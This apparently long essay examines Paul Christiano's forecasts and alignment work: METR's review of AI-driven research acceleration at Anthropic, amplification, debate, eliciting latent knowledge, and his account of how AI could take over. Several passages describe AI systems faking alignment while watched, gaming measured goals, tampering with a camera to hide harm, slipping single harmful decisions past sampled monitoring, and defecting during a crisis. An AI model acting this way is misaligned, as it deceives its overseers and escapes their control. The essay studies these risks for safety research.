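Christiano told Patel that his views had changed a great deal in the previous two months because of how well AI did at research tasks in computer science and mathematics, and because of days-old news from Anthropic and METR about Anthropic's rate of progress. He said the data were consistent with that rate having roughly doubled over the previous six to 12 months, after allowing for diminishing returns and compute bottlenecks.

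The news came from a report that METR published on 5 November. Its researchers had worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they saw material on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. They concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times.

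Outsiders can see one part of the evidence, a series of test scores. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one index, modelled on Epoch AI's. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's estimate that since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores include models that Anthropic has not released, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz writes, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that with only the public models one could argue for a single jump at the model called Mythos and no other change in pace. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 before METR added the newest internal models.

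The philosopher Toby Ord offered the best criticism of the line. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump, progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours reports this criticism and a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Shlegeris pointed out that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, but were the only part Anthropic had not redacted. That is true, but the public can check only the scores Ord criticized, not the redacted evidence Shlegeris appeals to.

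The cause of a speed-up matters more to Christiano's argument than its pace, because a speed-up that comes from buying more chips is not evidence that AI is accelerating its own development. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. Its best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that Anthropic's use of its own AI caused about 80% of it. The acceleration seems to begin in October 2025, around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, and several of Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI had sped up their areas a lot. This evidence is visible, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly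 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR has contradicted Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February argument about the risk from automated research and found that the argument did not support its conclusion. METR complained, among other things, that the company had relied on a small staff survey with badly framed questions. So in November its researchers gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic employees said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. If the employees were even roughly right, a twelvefold gain for individuals but only a twofold gain for the company would suggest that something else was limiting research, quite possibly chips.

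Christiano's account of the review was slightly wrong, at least as reported. According to Infobae, he told his Toronto audience on 10 November that three METR researchers had spent weeks at Anthropic and reached a conclusion similar to his, but could not publish their results. They had published them, with the redactions, five days earlier. He may have meant that they could not publish the evidence.

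Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers a different explanation for faster progress. Three of the four measures it examined had sped up since 2023, and the best fit was one trend line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Much of the acceleration could therefore come from a new way of training models, without AI systems doing any of the research. That probably explains a good part of the faster progress in 2024 and 2025. It is a weaker explanation for the year after October 2025, because METR's comparison period already includes many months of reasoning models.

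Even if METR is right about the pace and the cause, it has not shown that the ratio is above one. A tool that doubles everybody's speed once and then stops improving makes the trend line steeper, but still straight. To show that the feedback sustains itself, somebody would have to see the speed-up keep growing as AI improves. METR could not rule that out. Its researchers saw no bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said their view had changed several times during the review and they weren't confident in it. They also warned that their index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress.

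Anthropic has since changed its position. It had set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and in August it reported that the acceleration was below that. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic later said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed the threshold, partly based on what it expects from its next models.

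### Mathematics and freelance work

Christiano's other evidence is less technical. He told reporters in October that AI had made a decade's worth of progress in mathematics in a month. In the second Hinton Lecture, he said October's advances had surpassed those of the previous decade. He called this "an extremely alarming warning shot" for many people and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way.

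Nobody measures mathematical progress in decades, so the comparison is his impression, though not an unusual one. Rodriguez mentions a problem that went unsolved for 87 years until AI helped settle it. Later in November, after the lectures, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was originally 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has since cut it to 76,000.

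The inference from mathematics to machine learning is weaker, partly for reasons Christiano gave. He thought the two fields were a lot alike but called machine learning "messier", with more compute bottlenecks. A proof is right or wrong, and a computer can check it with little computation. Testing a new way of training a large model may require a large training run, and the result may be ambiguous. But he also noted that machine learning gets far more attention and investment, since companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are deliberately trying to automate their own research.

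Mathematics also shows the risk of relying on benchmarks. According to METR, AI's scores on mathematics tests have not started rising much faster, although AI is now solving problems that people had failed to solve for generations. A steady trend in scores can therefore hide a very large change in what the systems are useful for, as it did in October.

The freelance figure comes from a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. It tests AI systems on jobs that clients would otherwise give to freelancers, each about ten hours of work, and measures the share completed to an acceptable standard. In Toronto, Christiano said this share had risen from under 2% to around 40% in a year. His description fits the Remote Labor Index, which the Center and the company Scale AI published in October 2025. The best system then completed 2.5% of the projects, so his starting figure is a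 little low, but the rise from 2.5% is just as startling.

This example partly addresses METR's worry that only easily graded tasks have improved, because the jobs are paid work and many of them have no single correct answer. It is the most useful of his examples in that respect, but it is poor evidence of acceleration. When most of the tasks in a test are about equally hard, a system that improves at a constant rate fails nearly all of them for a long time and then passes many within a short period. The rise from 2% to 40% could therefore come from steady progress.

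### What he changed his mind about

In the second lecture, Christiano put the chance of sustained acceleration at around two thirds, up from about half two months earlier. He said he had low confidence in the data, and he did not claim that any of this proved the feedback was strong enough. The increase is modest after a month that he compared to a decade, which suggests that he had expected much of what he saw.

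Christiano's larger correction is about speed in general. He told Patel he was mostly happy with his past predictions about AI, but that his most obvious mistake was that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated". He said this had already been true a year earlier, before the recent evidence. Three years before the interview, Patel had called Christiano's forecasts for the most powerful AI, 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, "relatively modest".

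Neither correction affects his argument for continuity, since he could be wrong about the speed of progress and still be right that it would have no sudden jumps. His view always allowed for a fast takeoff, as he had told Wiblin in 2018. He seems to have misjudged how soon the period of rapid progress would begin, and how little the rest of the world would notice before it did.

### Why is revenue growth slowing?

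In their November interview, Patel asked Christiano why AI companies' revenues are growing more slowly if AI progress has doubled in speed. Customers don't pay for benchmark scores, so if models were really becoming useful twice as fast, one would expect sales to grow at an increasing rate.

Both facts could be true for several reasons. Customers can only buy released models, and Anthropic had not yet released the newest models behind METR's estimate. Anthropic also uses its strongest AI on its own research, which brings in no revenue until it leads to something the company can sell. And customers have to do the tedious work of fitting AI into their businesses, as Christiano said in 2023, so sales may trail ability by a year or more. METR's warning about easily graded tasks suggests a possibility less comfortable for Christiano, that AI has improved at what AI companies test and at their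 own kind of work, but much less at what most employers need.

The slowdown counts against reading the evidence broadly, to mean that AI in general is becoming useful twice as quickly. It is much weaker evidence against the feedback, because a company can automate its own research while the rest of the economy barely changes. But if that explanation is right, it weakens the prediction Christiano made in 2018.

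### A jump, a steep slope, or a failed test

His 2026 view would amount to a discontinuity only if some stage of AI arrived with no slightly weaker version before it. The record at Anthropic shows no such stage so far. Christiano had predicted a stage in which AI is only mediocre at improving AI. If METR's account is right, that stage began around October 2025 and has lasted more than a year, whereas Yudkowsky had allowed for it to last a month or an hour.

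That is a real success for Christiano, but only on the order of events. The ratio of efficiency to research effort has a critical point, like the reactor in Yudkowsky's comparison. At 0.9, the year of doubled progress would lead to a slower one, and at 1.5 to something like the top of the table. Anthropic's data isn't yet enough to tell the two cases apart, so the smooth past year is weak evidence about the next one.

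A fast continuous takeoff describes his present view much better, but it matters who is already using the slightly weaker AI when each new stage arrives. If a company keeps its newest model to itself for six months, the public is half a year behind at the ordinary pace of progress. At ten times that pace, the public is behind by what would ordinarily be five years of progress. The company's researchers would see fast but continuous progress, while everyone else, including governments and the makers of security software, would see a sudden jump. In 2018, the possibility of a secret lead like this gave Christiano the most sympathy for his opponents, and it is now central to his 2026 scenario.

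His four-year prediction is in more doubt. It requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one. Two ordinary years of 3% growth, followed by a year at 20% and another at 60%, would be enough. But those two faster years have to happen first, and AI companies' sales are still well under 1% of world output. Christiano thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. If superintelligence then transformed production straight away, growth would skip the intermediate years and his prediction would be false.

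The predicted four-year doubling could still happen if factories, robots and regulators held economic growth back for some years after superintelligence existed. But it would come too late to warn anybody, because AI could have military effects before economic ones.

Erdil and Besiroglu now defend the economic half of Christiano's old picture better than he does. In a 2025 interview, they put human-level AI in 2045 or later and rejected the intelligence explosion, but they were convinced that AI and many other changes would interact to produce explosive growth. His warning could hold even if they are right about the economy, because their argument doesn't rule out one company automating its own research. But they gave that interview before the evidence of 2026, and their date is hard to reconcile with a year in which AI went from completing almost none of a set of ten-hour jobs to completing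 two fifths of them.

Christiano's general principle, that ability rises smoothly where people try hard to improve it, has held up better than the prediction he drew from it. The prediction assumed that AI would spread through the economy about as quickly as it improved. But AI companies have tried hardest to improve AI's ability to do AI research, where they use the results themselves and need nobody's permission. As a result, that ability has risen ahead of AI's usefulness in hospitals or on building sites. Mowshowitz remarks that, except for the timing, the world Christiano now describes is very close to one he might have described in 2016. That is fair for most purposes, but the four-year test was a claim only about timing.

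## How did he propose to align systems built by ordinary machine learning?

If AI companies automate their own research first, as Christiano now expects, their staff will soon be judging work they can't follow. His alignment proposals have always addressed this problem. He first proposed having AI help people judge such work. By 2021 he had found kinds of knowledge that this help could not uncover, and he turned to getting a model to report what it knows. In 2023 he was looking for a mathematical definition of an explanation, and by 2026 he thought no single existing method had a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence.

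### Iterated amplification

In the 2018 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano said that most existing methods rely on an overseer smarter than the AI, who can tell whether its behaviour is good or follow what it is thinking. He thought aligning an AI was easier with such an overseer, so he split the problem into learning how to train an aligned AI when a smarter overseer is available and producing that overseer.

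Christiano proposed iterated amplification as a way to produce an overseer that can supervise an AI as it improves. At first the AI is weak, and a person can oversee it alone. Once it has useful abilities, the person uses several copies of it as assistants, and together they oversee the next round of training. For example, developers might have a model that summarises one page well and want one that can summarise a 400-page book.

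1. A person takes a 20-page chapter and gives one page to each of 20 copies of the model.
2. The person reads the 20 summaries and combines them into a summary of the chapter.
3. When the person has done this for many chapters, the developers train the model to produce the same chapter summaries by itself, in one step.
4. The person gives a chapter each to 20 copies of the improved model and combines their summaries into a summary of the book. The developers then train the model to do that by itself too.

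A third round would cover 20 books. The person never reads more than 20 short summaries at a time, although the text they cover grows twentyfold with each round. Jeff Wu, Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI tried a similar method on real books in 2021. For about 5% of the books, the model's summaries were as good as human-written ones.

The version Christiano described to Wiblin trains the AI on scores instead of imitation. He asked Wiblin to imagine a smart person overseen by a team of 20 very slightly less smart people. In training, the team is made up of copies of the AI that are "one gradient step behind" it, meaning a single tiny adjustment separates them from the AI they judge. The AI proposes an action. The team breaks the question of how good the action is into easier questions, divides these among its members and settles on a score. Training then nudges the AI towards actions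 that score higher, the team gets copies of the improved AI, and the process repeats.

He hoped that this would let supervision keep up with the AI's abilities. A human overseer's intelligence is fixed, but a team of copies of the AI improves whenever the AI does, and it never has to judge anything much smarter than its members. He said that by the time training produced a superintelligent AI, the person's part would be minimal.

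The team also has to make the AI reliable, which Christiano said nobody understood well. With good grades, an AI learns to behave well in the situations that come up in training, but it may behave quite differently in others. The team could invent situations in which the AI might misbehave, make them hard to distinguish from real ones, and penalise any bad behaviour. It could also use tools that show how the AI is reasoning and penalise bad reasoning directly.

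Christiano, Shlegeris and Dario Amodei published experiments on amplification later in 2018. They trained models on small puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a network, and used a short program instead of a person to break the problems down. The experiments showed that a model can learn this way when somebody already knows how to split the task. They did not test whether people can split up the tasks that matter, or whether a team of well-behaved copies is itself well behaved. Christiano acknowledged both gaps in the interview.

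Some critics thought the first of these gaps was fatal, because organising 20 AIs into a team that is both aligned and smarter than its members might require solving the whole alignment problem. In the book example, for instance, if a sentence on page 30 changes the meaning of an event on page 212, neither copy that read those pages has any reason to mention it, and the person never finds out. Other critics thought the reliability problem was impossible to solve. Christiano knew of no fundamental reason why it should be, but agreed that it looked really hard.

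Some people also thought the scheme unnecessary, either because a modest AI that helped with the alignment problem would be enough or because the problem would be easy by the time anyone faced it. A listener had written to Wiblin that amplification was the most promising approach largely because it was the only real proposal anybody had made. Christiano agreed that few people were trying to write down a scheme that would still work however capable AI became. Most machine-learning researchers preferred to wait until they had built the systems, and MIRI thought that patching current methods was hopeless.

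### Debate

Christiano also worked on a method at OpenAI in which two AIs argue in front of a person. One proposes an action and the other attacks it. They go back and forth until the person decides who won, and both are trained to win. The method is meant for cases like the particle accelerator in his 2018 example, whose design nobody can understand. The person only has to recognise a flaw in the design when the critic points it out.

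He thought debate might be powerful because a short argument can test a very large number of claims. Suppose a proposal rests on ten claims, each of which rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. The bottom level has a million claims, too many for a person to check. But the critic can pick the weakest claim at each level, so the judge follows only six steps. If the critic can't win by any route, that is evidence that all million claims hold.

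Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei made this precise in *AI safety via debate* (2018), using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge working alone can confirm an answer that is quick to check, like a completed sudoku. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle much harder questions, such as who wins certain board games when both sides play perfectly. In their experiment, a simple program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. The program's accuracy rose from 59% to 89% when two AIs took turns choosing the pixels to support rival answers.

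In the interview, Christiano worried less about these results than about whether debate between imperfect debaters favours the truth at all. He said that someone who knew nothing about the matter should guess that it doesn't, because only a few of the things one could argue for are true and a judge might prefer whatever sounds nicest. When Wiblin suggested that one debater would be honest and the other deceptive, Christiano corrected him, saying that nobody assigns the debaters to sides, so both will lie if lying wins.

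He hoped that there was some level of judgement above which the truth tends to win debates, and that people were above it. A judge who can settle easy questions by instinct could then settle slightly harder ones after a short debate, and still harder ones by using a short debate to decide who won a long one. But he found it "incredibly intimidating" to consider the extreme case, where a clever person who knows no calculus has to judge two physicists arguing about the results of an experiment. Occasional mistakes by the judge didn't worry him, because random errors average out over many debates, even if the judge is right only 60% of the time. The danger comes from consistent mistakes, which the AI will learn to exploit.

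People can study this question without advanced AI by having experts argue in front of a layman, and Christiano thought the answer would matter well beyond AI. The later evidence is mixed. In 2020, after experiments in which people debated one another, Christiano and Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, described a serious problem. A dishonest debater can build a long, complicated argument that contains a mistake without knowing where the mistake is. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but also unable to find the mistake, so the judge can't tell the argument from a sound one.

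Akbir Khan and colleagues got a more encouraging result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They asked people questions about stories they hadn't read. People answered 60% correctly with no help and 88% correctly after watching two models debate. But those people would have understood the stories if they had read them, whereas the layman who judges the physicists lacks the ability to understand the physics.

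Christiano thought it very likely that amplification and debate would either both work or both fail, because they depend on the same hope that people can reach the truth about a huge question through small ones. He listed three remaining obstacles to both. Human judgements are expensive, so developers would need models to imitate the judge most of the time. AI was barely able to hold an interesting debate. And nobody knew whether the methods were safe to rely on, which he thought mattered most. He considered it realistic that developers would soon be able to train a powerful AI this way, before anyone had worked out whether they should.

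### The height of the Eiffel Tower

By 2021, when Filan interviewed him, Christiano could say more exactly where these methods stop working. They depend on what he and others called the factored cognition hypothesis, the hope that people can break any task down into pieces simple enough for one person. He said that if you ran the training backwards, you would see the hardest thing the AI ever learned break down into easier tasks, and those into still easier ones, until you reached tasks a person can do unaided. He thought the methods could safely teach, at most, roughly the tasks that break down this way.

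The limit is high, but some simple facts lie beyond it. Nobody can work out the height of the Eiffel Tower by answering a series of easier questions; someone has to measure it, or read a page by someone who did. Ordinary machine learning picks up millions of facts like this from its training data. A team of copies can't work out whether the newest version is right about such a fact, and competition makes it hard to do without them. Christiano told Filan that he was terrified of an AI whose proposals were likely to be profitable for reasons he didn't understand and likely to be disastrous for reasons he also didn't understand.

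His next idea was to train a reference manual instead of a model. Ordinary training adjusts a network's numbers until it predicts the data well, such as the next word on a web page. He proposed adjusting the contents of a manual until people who trusted it made the best predictions. The manual would include the height of the Eiffel Tower, for example, because that fact helps with some predictions. People could then use the manual and teams of AI assistants to answer questions that the training data doesn't cover. The facts would still come from the data, but people would decide how to use them.

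Much of what a network learns can't be written as text that anyone could use, so if the manual has to be text, Christiano said, "you're completely screwed". An image classifier may have learned that a certain curve often belongs to a book, and describing thousands of such associations would take a great many words. A network might also represent the world as atoms that move from one instant to the next. Someone given a billion numbers describing those atoms could say where the atoms were, but not where the people were.

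### Getting a model to report what it knows

If people can't hold the knowledge themselves, they need to be able to rely on the model to tell them what it has learned. RLHF can't provide this, because it depends on people's own judgement of which behaviour is better. Christiano told Filan that he liked RLHF as a research subject because this dependence is so clear.

He used emails to show how quickly that can fail. People could grade an AI's emails as soon as they read them. But an AI that has sent a hundred billion emails will soon predict better than they can which ones will get a reply. They could wait for the replies instead, or look back after three years and ask whether the AI had helped them build a lasting friendship. Waiting longer makes the emails easier to judge, but it also gives the AI more chances to influence what people see and how they feel about it.

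Suppose an AI can predict what cameras would show after each of ten possible actions, and people choose the future they like best. Nine of the videos make no sense to them and one shows a pleasant, orderly world, so they choose that one. The same video could come from an action that makes the world pleasant and orderly, or from one that builds a pleasant village in front of the camera and keeps the camera from turning.

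Christiano thought one reason for hope was that an AI staging the village has to be able to predict what the camera would show if it turned. So the information is somewhere in the network, and researchers need a way to get it out. The obvious way is to train the AI to answer questions, using cases where people already know the answer. Researchers show it scenes with and without cats, ask whether there is a cat, and correct its mistakes.

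But there are two ways to pass this test. One AI learns to translate what it knows into human terms, and it answers yes when there is a cat. Another learns to predict what a person would say, and it answers yes when a person would think there was a cat. Their answers differ only when people are wrong, as they would be about the village, so more correctly labeled examples don't help to tell them apart. The second may even be easier to learn, because the AI needs a model of people anyway to predict what they will say and do.

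Later the same month, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out this problem in a long report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond, and a thief who tampers with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The report goes through a series of proposed solutions and, for each, describes a case in which it fails. In the interview, Christiano explained how he had arrived at the problem, which helps show why he considered it so central. He had already tried to extend human judgement with teams, debates and manuals, and none of them could solve it.

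The ideas he described to Filan all add something to the training target besides correct answers. One is to prefer a translation that is simple or quick to compute. Another is to check that the answers fit together. If there is barking, for example, there is probably a dog, and an AI that answers otherwise has gone wrong even if nobody can check either answer. A third, which he had moved on to, is to examine why the answers fit together. If a single connection in the network links barking to dogs, the agreement probably reflects how the model represents the world. Agreement that depends on a huge set of unrelated numbers is more suspicious. He told Filan that none of these ideas quite worked.

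A truthful answer would also not be enough if the AI behaved well in every test and then did something terrible once in a quadrillion decisions. Christiano favoured attacking the AI in a sandbox, where nobody carries out the actions it proposes, and making the attackers' job as easy as possible. They might not find a web page that provokes the AI, but they could change the activity of its artificial neurons directly and see whether it would then do harm. The results of such changes are hard to interpret because almost any action is right in some circumstances, and an attacker who makes the AI send a strange message doesn't know what the AI took the situation to be.

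Christiano had spent years mostly writing code, but since the previous year he had worked mostly at whiteboards. He would invent a simple case in which the best existing methods produced an AI that killed everyone, design a method that handled the case, and then look for a new case that defeated it. He didn't mind if the cases were unrealistic, since a method that survived all of them would be very safe. But he may have rejected methods that would work well on the networks people actually train.

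### Explanations that fall short of proof

By 2023, when Patel interviewed him, Christiano was working on a much more general version of the question of why a model's answers fit together. ARC had four people working full time on what it would mean to explain a network's behaviour.

Other researchers already try to explain networks by describing what their parts seem to do, and Christiano thought more people should do that work than join his project. Anthropic, for instance, found a mechanism in small language models that continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A comes up again, the model tends to predict B. But nobody has said exactly what would make such a description correct or complete. Christiano thought this gap would matter more as models grew, because their parts may not match any idea people have, and because developers who want to automate the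 work will have to specify what counts as success.

He wanted an explanation of a model's behaviour to resemble a proof. It would start with the numbers that make up the network, use them to show that certain internal signals must rise and fall together, and derive further facts until it reached the behaviour, for instance that the model predicts B at least 30% of the time. Running the model on a million examples can confirm the 30%, but it doesn't show which fact about the network's internals is responsible.

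Christiano expected an explanation to be about as large as the model, with a trillion numbers for a trillion-number network. A computer would find and check it, and people would not read it. He also didn't want an explanation for everything. A network with a billion numbers can give a billion correct answers by coincidence, because training adjusted the numbers to fit. But if it is right about every possible thousand-word text, there has to be a reason, because there are far too many texts for luck.

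Christiano gave an example of how an explanation of a model's behavior would be used to detect a dangerous model. He imagined a model that never stabs anyone in training, but only because it always concludes that somebody is watching. This is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because that serves goals it would pursue differently once it could. A correct explanation of this behavior has to include the model's conclusion that it is being watched, although only as an unlabelled quantity that is always high. If the model later meets a situation in which the quantity is low, the explanation no longer applies, and an alarm goes off before the model has done anything, even if nobody knows what the quantity means.

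The method would flag an input only when the facts that the explanation depends on have changed, including when the model still behaves well but for a different reason than before. An ordinary alarm for unusual inputs would be useless, because every real situation is unusual in some way.

Patel asked what would happen if the model had read Christiano's papers and learned to disguise its thoughts. Christiano replied that the model would still have to behave differently in training and afterwards, so something inside it must differ too. If it ever checks which situation it is in, that check becomes part of the explanation. This reply is convincing if the explanation is complete, so the scheme depends on computers finding complete explanations of very large models, which nobody has done.

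Patel also pointed out that somebody would have to run the test constantly. Christiano thought it might be enough to test one decision in a thousand, since a robot rebellion would need many AIs to cooperate. If a plot required 10,000 suspicious decisions, the chance of testing none of them would be about one in 22,000. But if one decision were enough, such as handing over a password, it would go untested 999 times out of 1,000.

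He thought this kind of explanation could be possible where proof was not, because it does not need to be certain. A proof has to rule out everything that could go wrong, but Christiano would accept a best guess that takes account of everything noticed so far and changes when somebody notices something new. He said mathematicians and physicists reason like this all the time, and that mathematicians often treat prime numbers as if they were random. The table shows an estimate made this way of how many pairs of primes below one million differ by two, such as 11 and 13, starting from the fact that 78,498 numbers below a million are prime.

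| What the estimate takes into account | Expected number of pairs |
|---|---|
| How common primes are, and nothing else | 6,162 |
| Two numbers that are two apart are both odd or both even | 12,324 |
| How often one of them is a multiple of 3 | 9,243 |
| How often one of them is a multiple of 5 | 8,665 |
| How often one of them is a multiple of 7 | 8,425 |
| The same for every larger prime | 8,136 |
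| Actual number | 8,169 |

Each line corrects the previous one for a specific reason, and the final estimate is within half a percent of the truth. The estimate isn't a proof, since some further pattern could always make it wrong. Christiano made the same point about the Riemann Hypothesis. A simple argument suggested that it was true unless the primes had some surprising structure, and mathematicians had spent their effort trying to rule out such structure. The length of the 2026 proof gives some idea of how much work it can take to get from a good guess to certainty.

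He knew that most people would expect explaining a network to be much harder than training one. He suspected that explaining seemed harder because developers spend enormous amounts of computing power on finding networks and almost none on finding explanations, which nobody can search for automatically without a definition of an explanation. With a definition, a computer could adjust the numbers in the explanation along with those in the network, and the two searches might be about equally hard. He called this conjecture, and ARC had no results on real networks to support it. Earlier in 2023, ARC had offered a prize for solving one of its open problems, and nobody had won.

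In 2022 he and two colleagues published *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a paper about estimates like the one in the table. Most of it is about mathematics, and its goal is a general procedure that turns any set of such arguments into an estimate. Christiano explained the purpose of this procedure much better in his conversation with Patel. He also put the chance of getting everything he wanted from explanations at "1020 percent" in the transcript, presumably 10% to 20%, and thought useful partial results were more likely.

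### Did RLHF do more harm than good?

While Christiano was working on problems that RLHF can't solve, RLHF helped make ChatGPT a success. Some people who worry about AI thought he had made things worse, because ChatGPT drew billions of dollars and many talented people into AI and so brought dangerous systems closer.

He answered in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, where he stood behind his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He argued that RLHF had not mattered much commercially, because training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and others would have developed it as it became more valuable. He also thought that holding such methods back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then face a more abrupt change. But he thought RLHF research should count as alignment research only if it addressed real alignment problems.

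He conceded more when Patel raised the matter that October. He thought slower AI development would be quite good on balance, and he guessed that the publicity around ChatGPT had done more harm than good. He wasn't sure, because governments had begun to prepare for AI much faster than before. He also thought that without ChatGPT, GPT-4 or its successor would probably have caused the same stir, with less time left before AI became dangerous. But he believed that alignment research as a whole significantly reduced the risk of takeover before it sped AI up by as much as a year.

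His defence that others would have invented RLHF is plausible, and he told Patel that his part was mostly to make it happen sooner. But if RLHF was bound to appear soon, he did little good as well as little harm by inventing it.

He also told Patel that if faster progress were bad only because it left less time for alignment research, alignment research could not possibly do more harm than good. That doesn't follow, because a method can solve the easy alignment problems while bringing forward the date by which somebody has to solve the hard ones. Christiano said that RLHF fixes some "very dumb" failures, such as a model copying the odd things people write online, but doesn't address most of the reasons people worry about alignment. If so, the critics only have to show that the lost time mattered more than what RLHF taught researchers about the harder problems. In 2026 he admitted that AI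 had moved much faster than he expected, which makes that time look more valuable but doesn't show that RLHF caused the faster progress.

Patel objected more broadly that any method that makes AI do what its owner wants will also work for a dictator. Christiano agreed completely. Even an authoritarian ruler depends on many people to carry out his orders, and obedient AI would remove that limit. He said it was reasonable to fear the whole technology for this reason, and that anyone who thought AI was bad on balance, even apart from takeover, could well conclude that alignment research did harm. But he thought it would be crazy to start by removing the part that makes AI do what people ask, because limiting computing power or capabilities would give the same protection with less sacrificed.

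Christiano preferred alignment methods good enough that companies would adopt them out of self-interest, as they had with RLHF. He wanted training methods that work at least as well as ordinary training and don't lead to deceptive alignment or to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Then nobody would have to choose between safety and a better product. But by the same reasoning, a successful alignment method will usually make AI more attractive to build.

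### Less than even odds

According to Patel's November 2026 summary, Christiano thinks companies can fix the reward hacks they find and build better graders to score models' work, which will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes AIs will find the solution during the intelligence explosion.

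This doesn't mean he thinks failure is more likely than success overall. If three independent methods each had a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 66%. But his methods aren't independent. He said in 2018 that amplification and debate would probably succeed or fail together, and better graders depend on much the same thing, which is someone or something being able to recognise good work.

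The hope that AI will solve alignment grew out of Christiano's 2018 plan, but it relies more heavily on AI. In amplification, people and AIs judge a system only slightly more capable than they are, and the method stays the same as the systems improve. Now AIs are supposed to invent the method as well, while capability may be rising ten times as fast as before. People will have to decide whether a proposed method works, and they have no computer check for alignment like the one for mathematical proofs. That may be as hard as judging the infrastructure bill Christiano mentioned to Filan, whose merits he could not have judged by reading it.

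If a good explanation could be defined so that a computer could score explanations of a model's behaviour, AIs might be able to search for them without any person having to follow the argument, at least for some questions. That makes ARC's work more useful if research becomes automated, which is a reason to pursue it even though it may not be finished in time.

Not everyone thinks theory is worth the effort at this stage. A 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment blog argued that methods such as RLHF can, at least under ideal circumstances, align early human-level AI well enough without any deep breakthrough, and that researchers were unlikely to get a working theory of misalignment in the short term. Christiano's view of the next few generations of models is similar. The disagreement is mostly about later models and whether anyone should be preparing for them now. The Alignment Research Center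 still says on its website that it expects present methods to lead to severe misalignment if developers scale them up far enough.

In 2026 Christiano returned to the centre as its executive director. He wrote in *Returning to ARC* that he would spend most of the next six months finding explanations of what networks do and using them to detect and correct misalignment. He called this an "ambitious bet" and said he was excited about its chances. That sounds more confident than his August lecture, which presented the same work as a backup that would probably fail. The two statements are consistent if work with a low chance of success is still worth doing because there are so few alternatives.

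The centre's researchers also differ in how hopeful they are. One wrote on the Alignment Research Center's blog that its theoretical work had advanced faster in 2025 than at any time since the writer first joined as an intern in 2022. The same blog links to a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former colleague, about the obstacles the work faces.

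## How would AI systems take over, in his account?

*What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano's best-known written account, starts after companies and governments have handed much of their work to AI built by ordinary machine learning, as they would in his gradual takeoff. People then lose control either slowly, because the AI pursues poor measures of what they want, or quickly, through something like an AI revolt. He does not expect a takeover to begin with one brilliant machine escaping from a laboratory.

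### The slow failure and the fast one

The slow failure doesn't require AI with bad intentions. Machine learning is good at pursuing measurable goals, but much of what people want is hard to measure. A company can train AI to raise profits, and a police force can train it to reduce complaints. These measures work well enough at first, since most profits come from selling people things they want. Better systems find easier ways to improve the numbers, and the easiest way to reduce complaints about the police may be to hide their failures or frighten people out of complaining. For a while people notice such tricks and improve the measures. Eventually they can't follow what is going on, and their own reasoning can't compete with systems that have become expert at persuading them. Many of them are getting richer meanwhile, so sensible people disagree about whether anything is wrong.

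The fast failure comes from the programs that training selects. Developers search through a huge number of possible programs and keep the ones that score well. Some of these may seek influence, and they would score well too, because good work gets a system more responsibility. They behave well as long as doing so gains them influence. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack weakens human control, and a few systems stop doing their jobs. This disrupts the others, more of them defect, and the failures spread until people cannot recover.

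On AXRP (2021), Christiano gave an example that combines the two failures. An AI is trying to raise a measured quantity, people's approval of a video, so it builds a pleasant village in front of the camera and makes sure that nobody can turn the camera. A bad measure can therefore produce an AI that works against people even if it only ever aimed for a good score.

### A world that already runs on AI

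Christiano gave his fullest spoken account before 2026 in a talk to a workshop of researchers, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023). He asked them to imagine AI that runs warehouses, factories and data centres, writes most code, makes most trades, handles complicated lawsuits and would fight a war if one broke out. He called this the setting for the most likely catastrophe, though not the only one.

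Christiano did not think it was bad in itself for people to live in a world they don't understand; they already do. He would not know what was going on in an Amazon warehouse, but he trusts that somebody has arranged it sensibly. He said that even a data centre seems to him a little like an organism, which recovers from damage in ways he couldn't quite explain. In the world he described, by contrast, no human would know the details.

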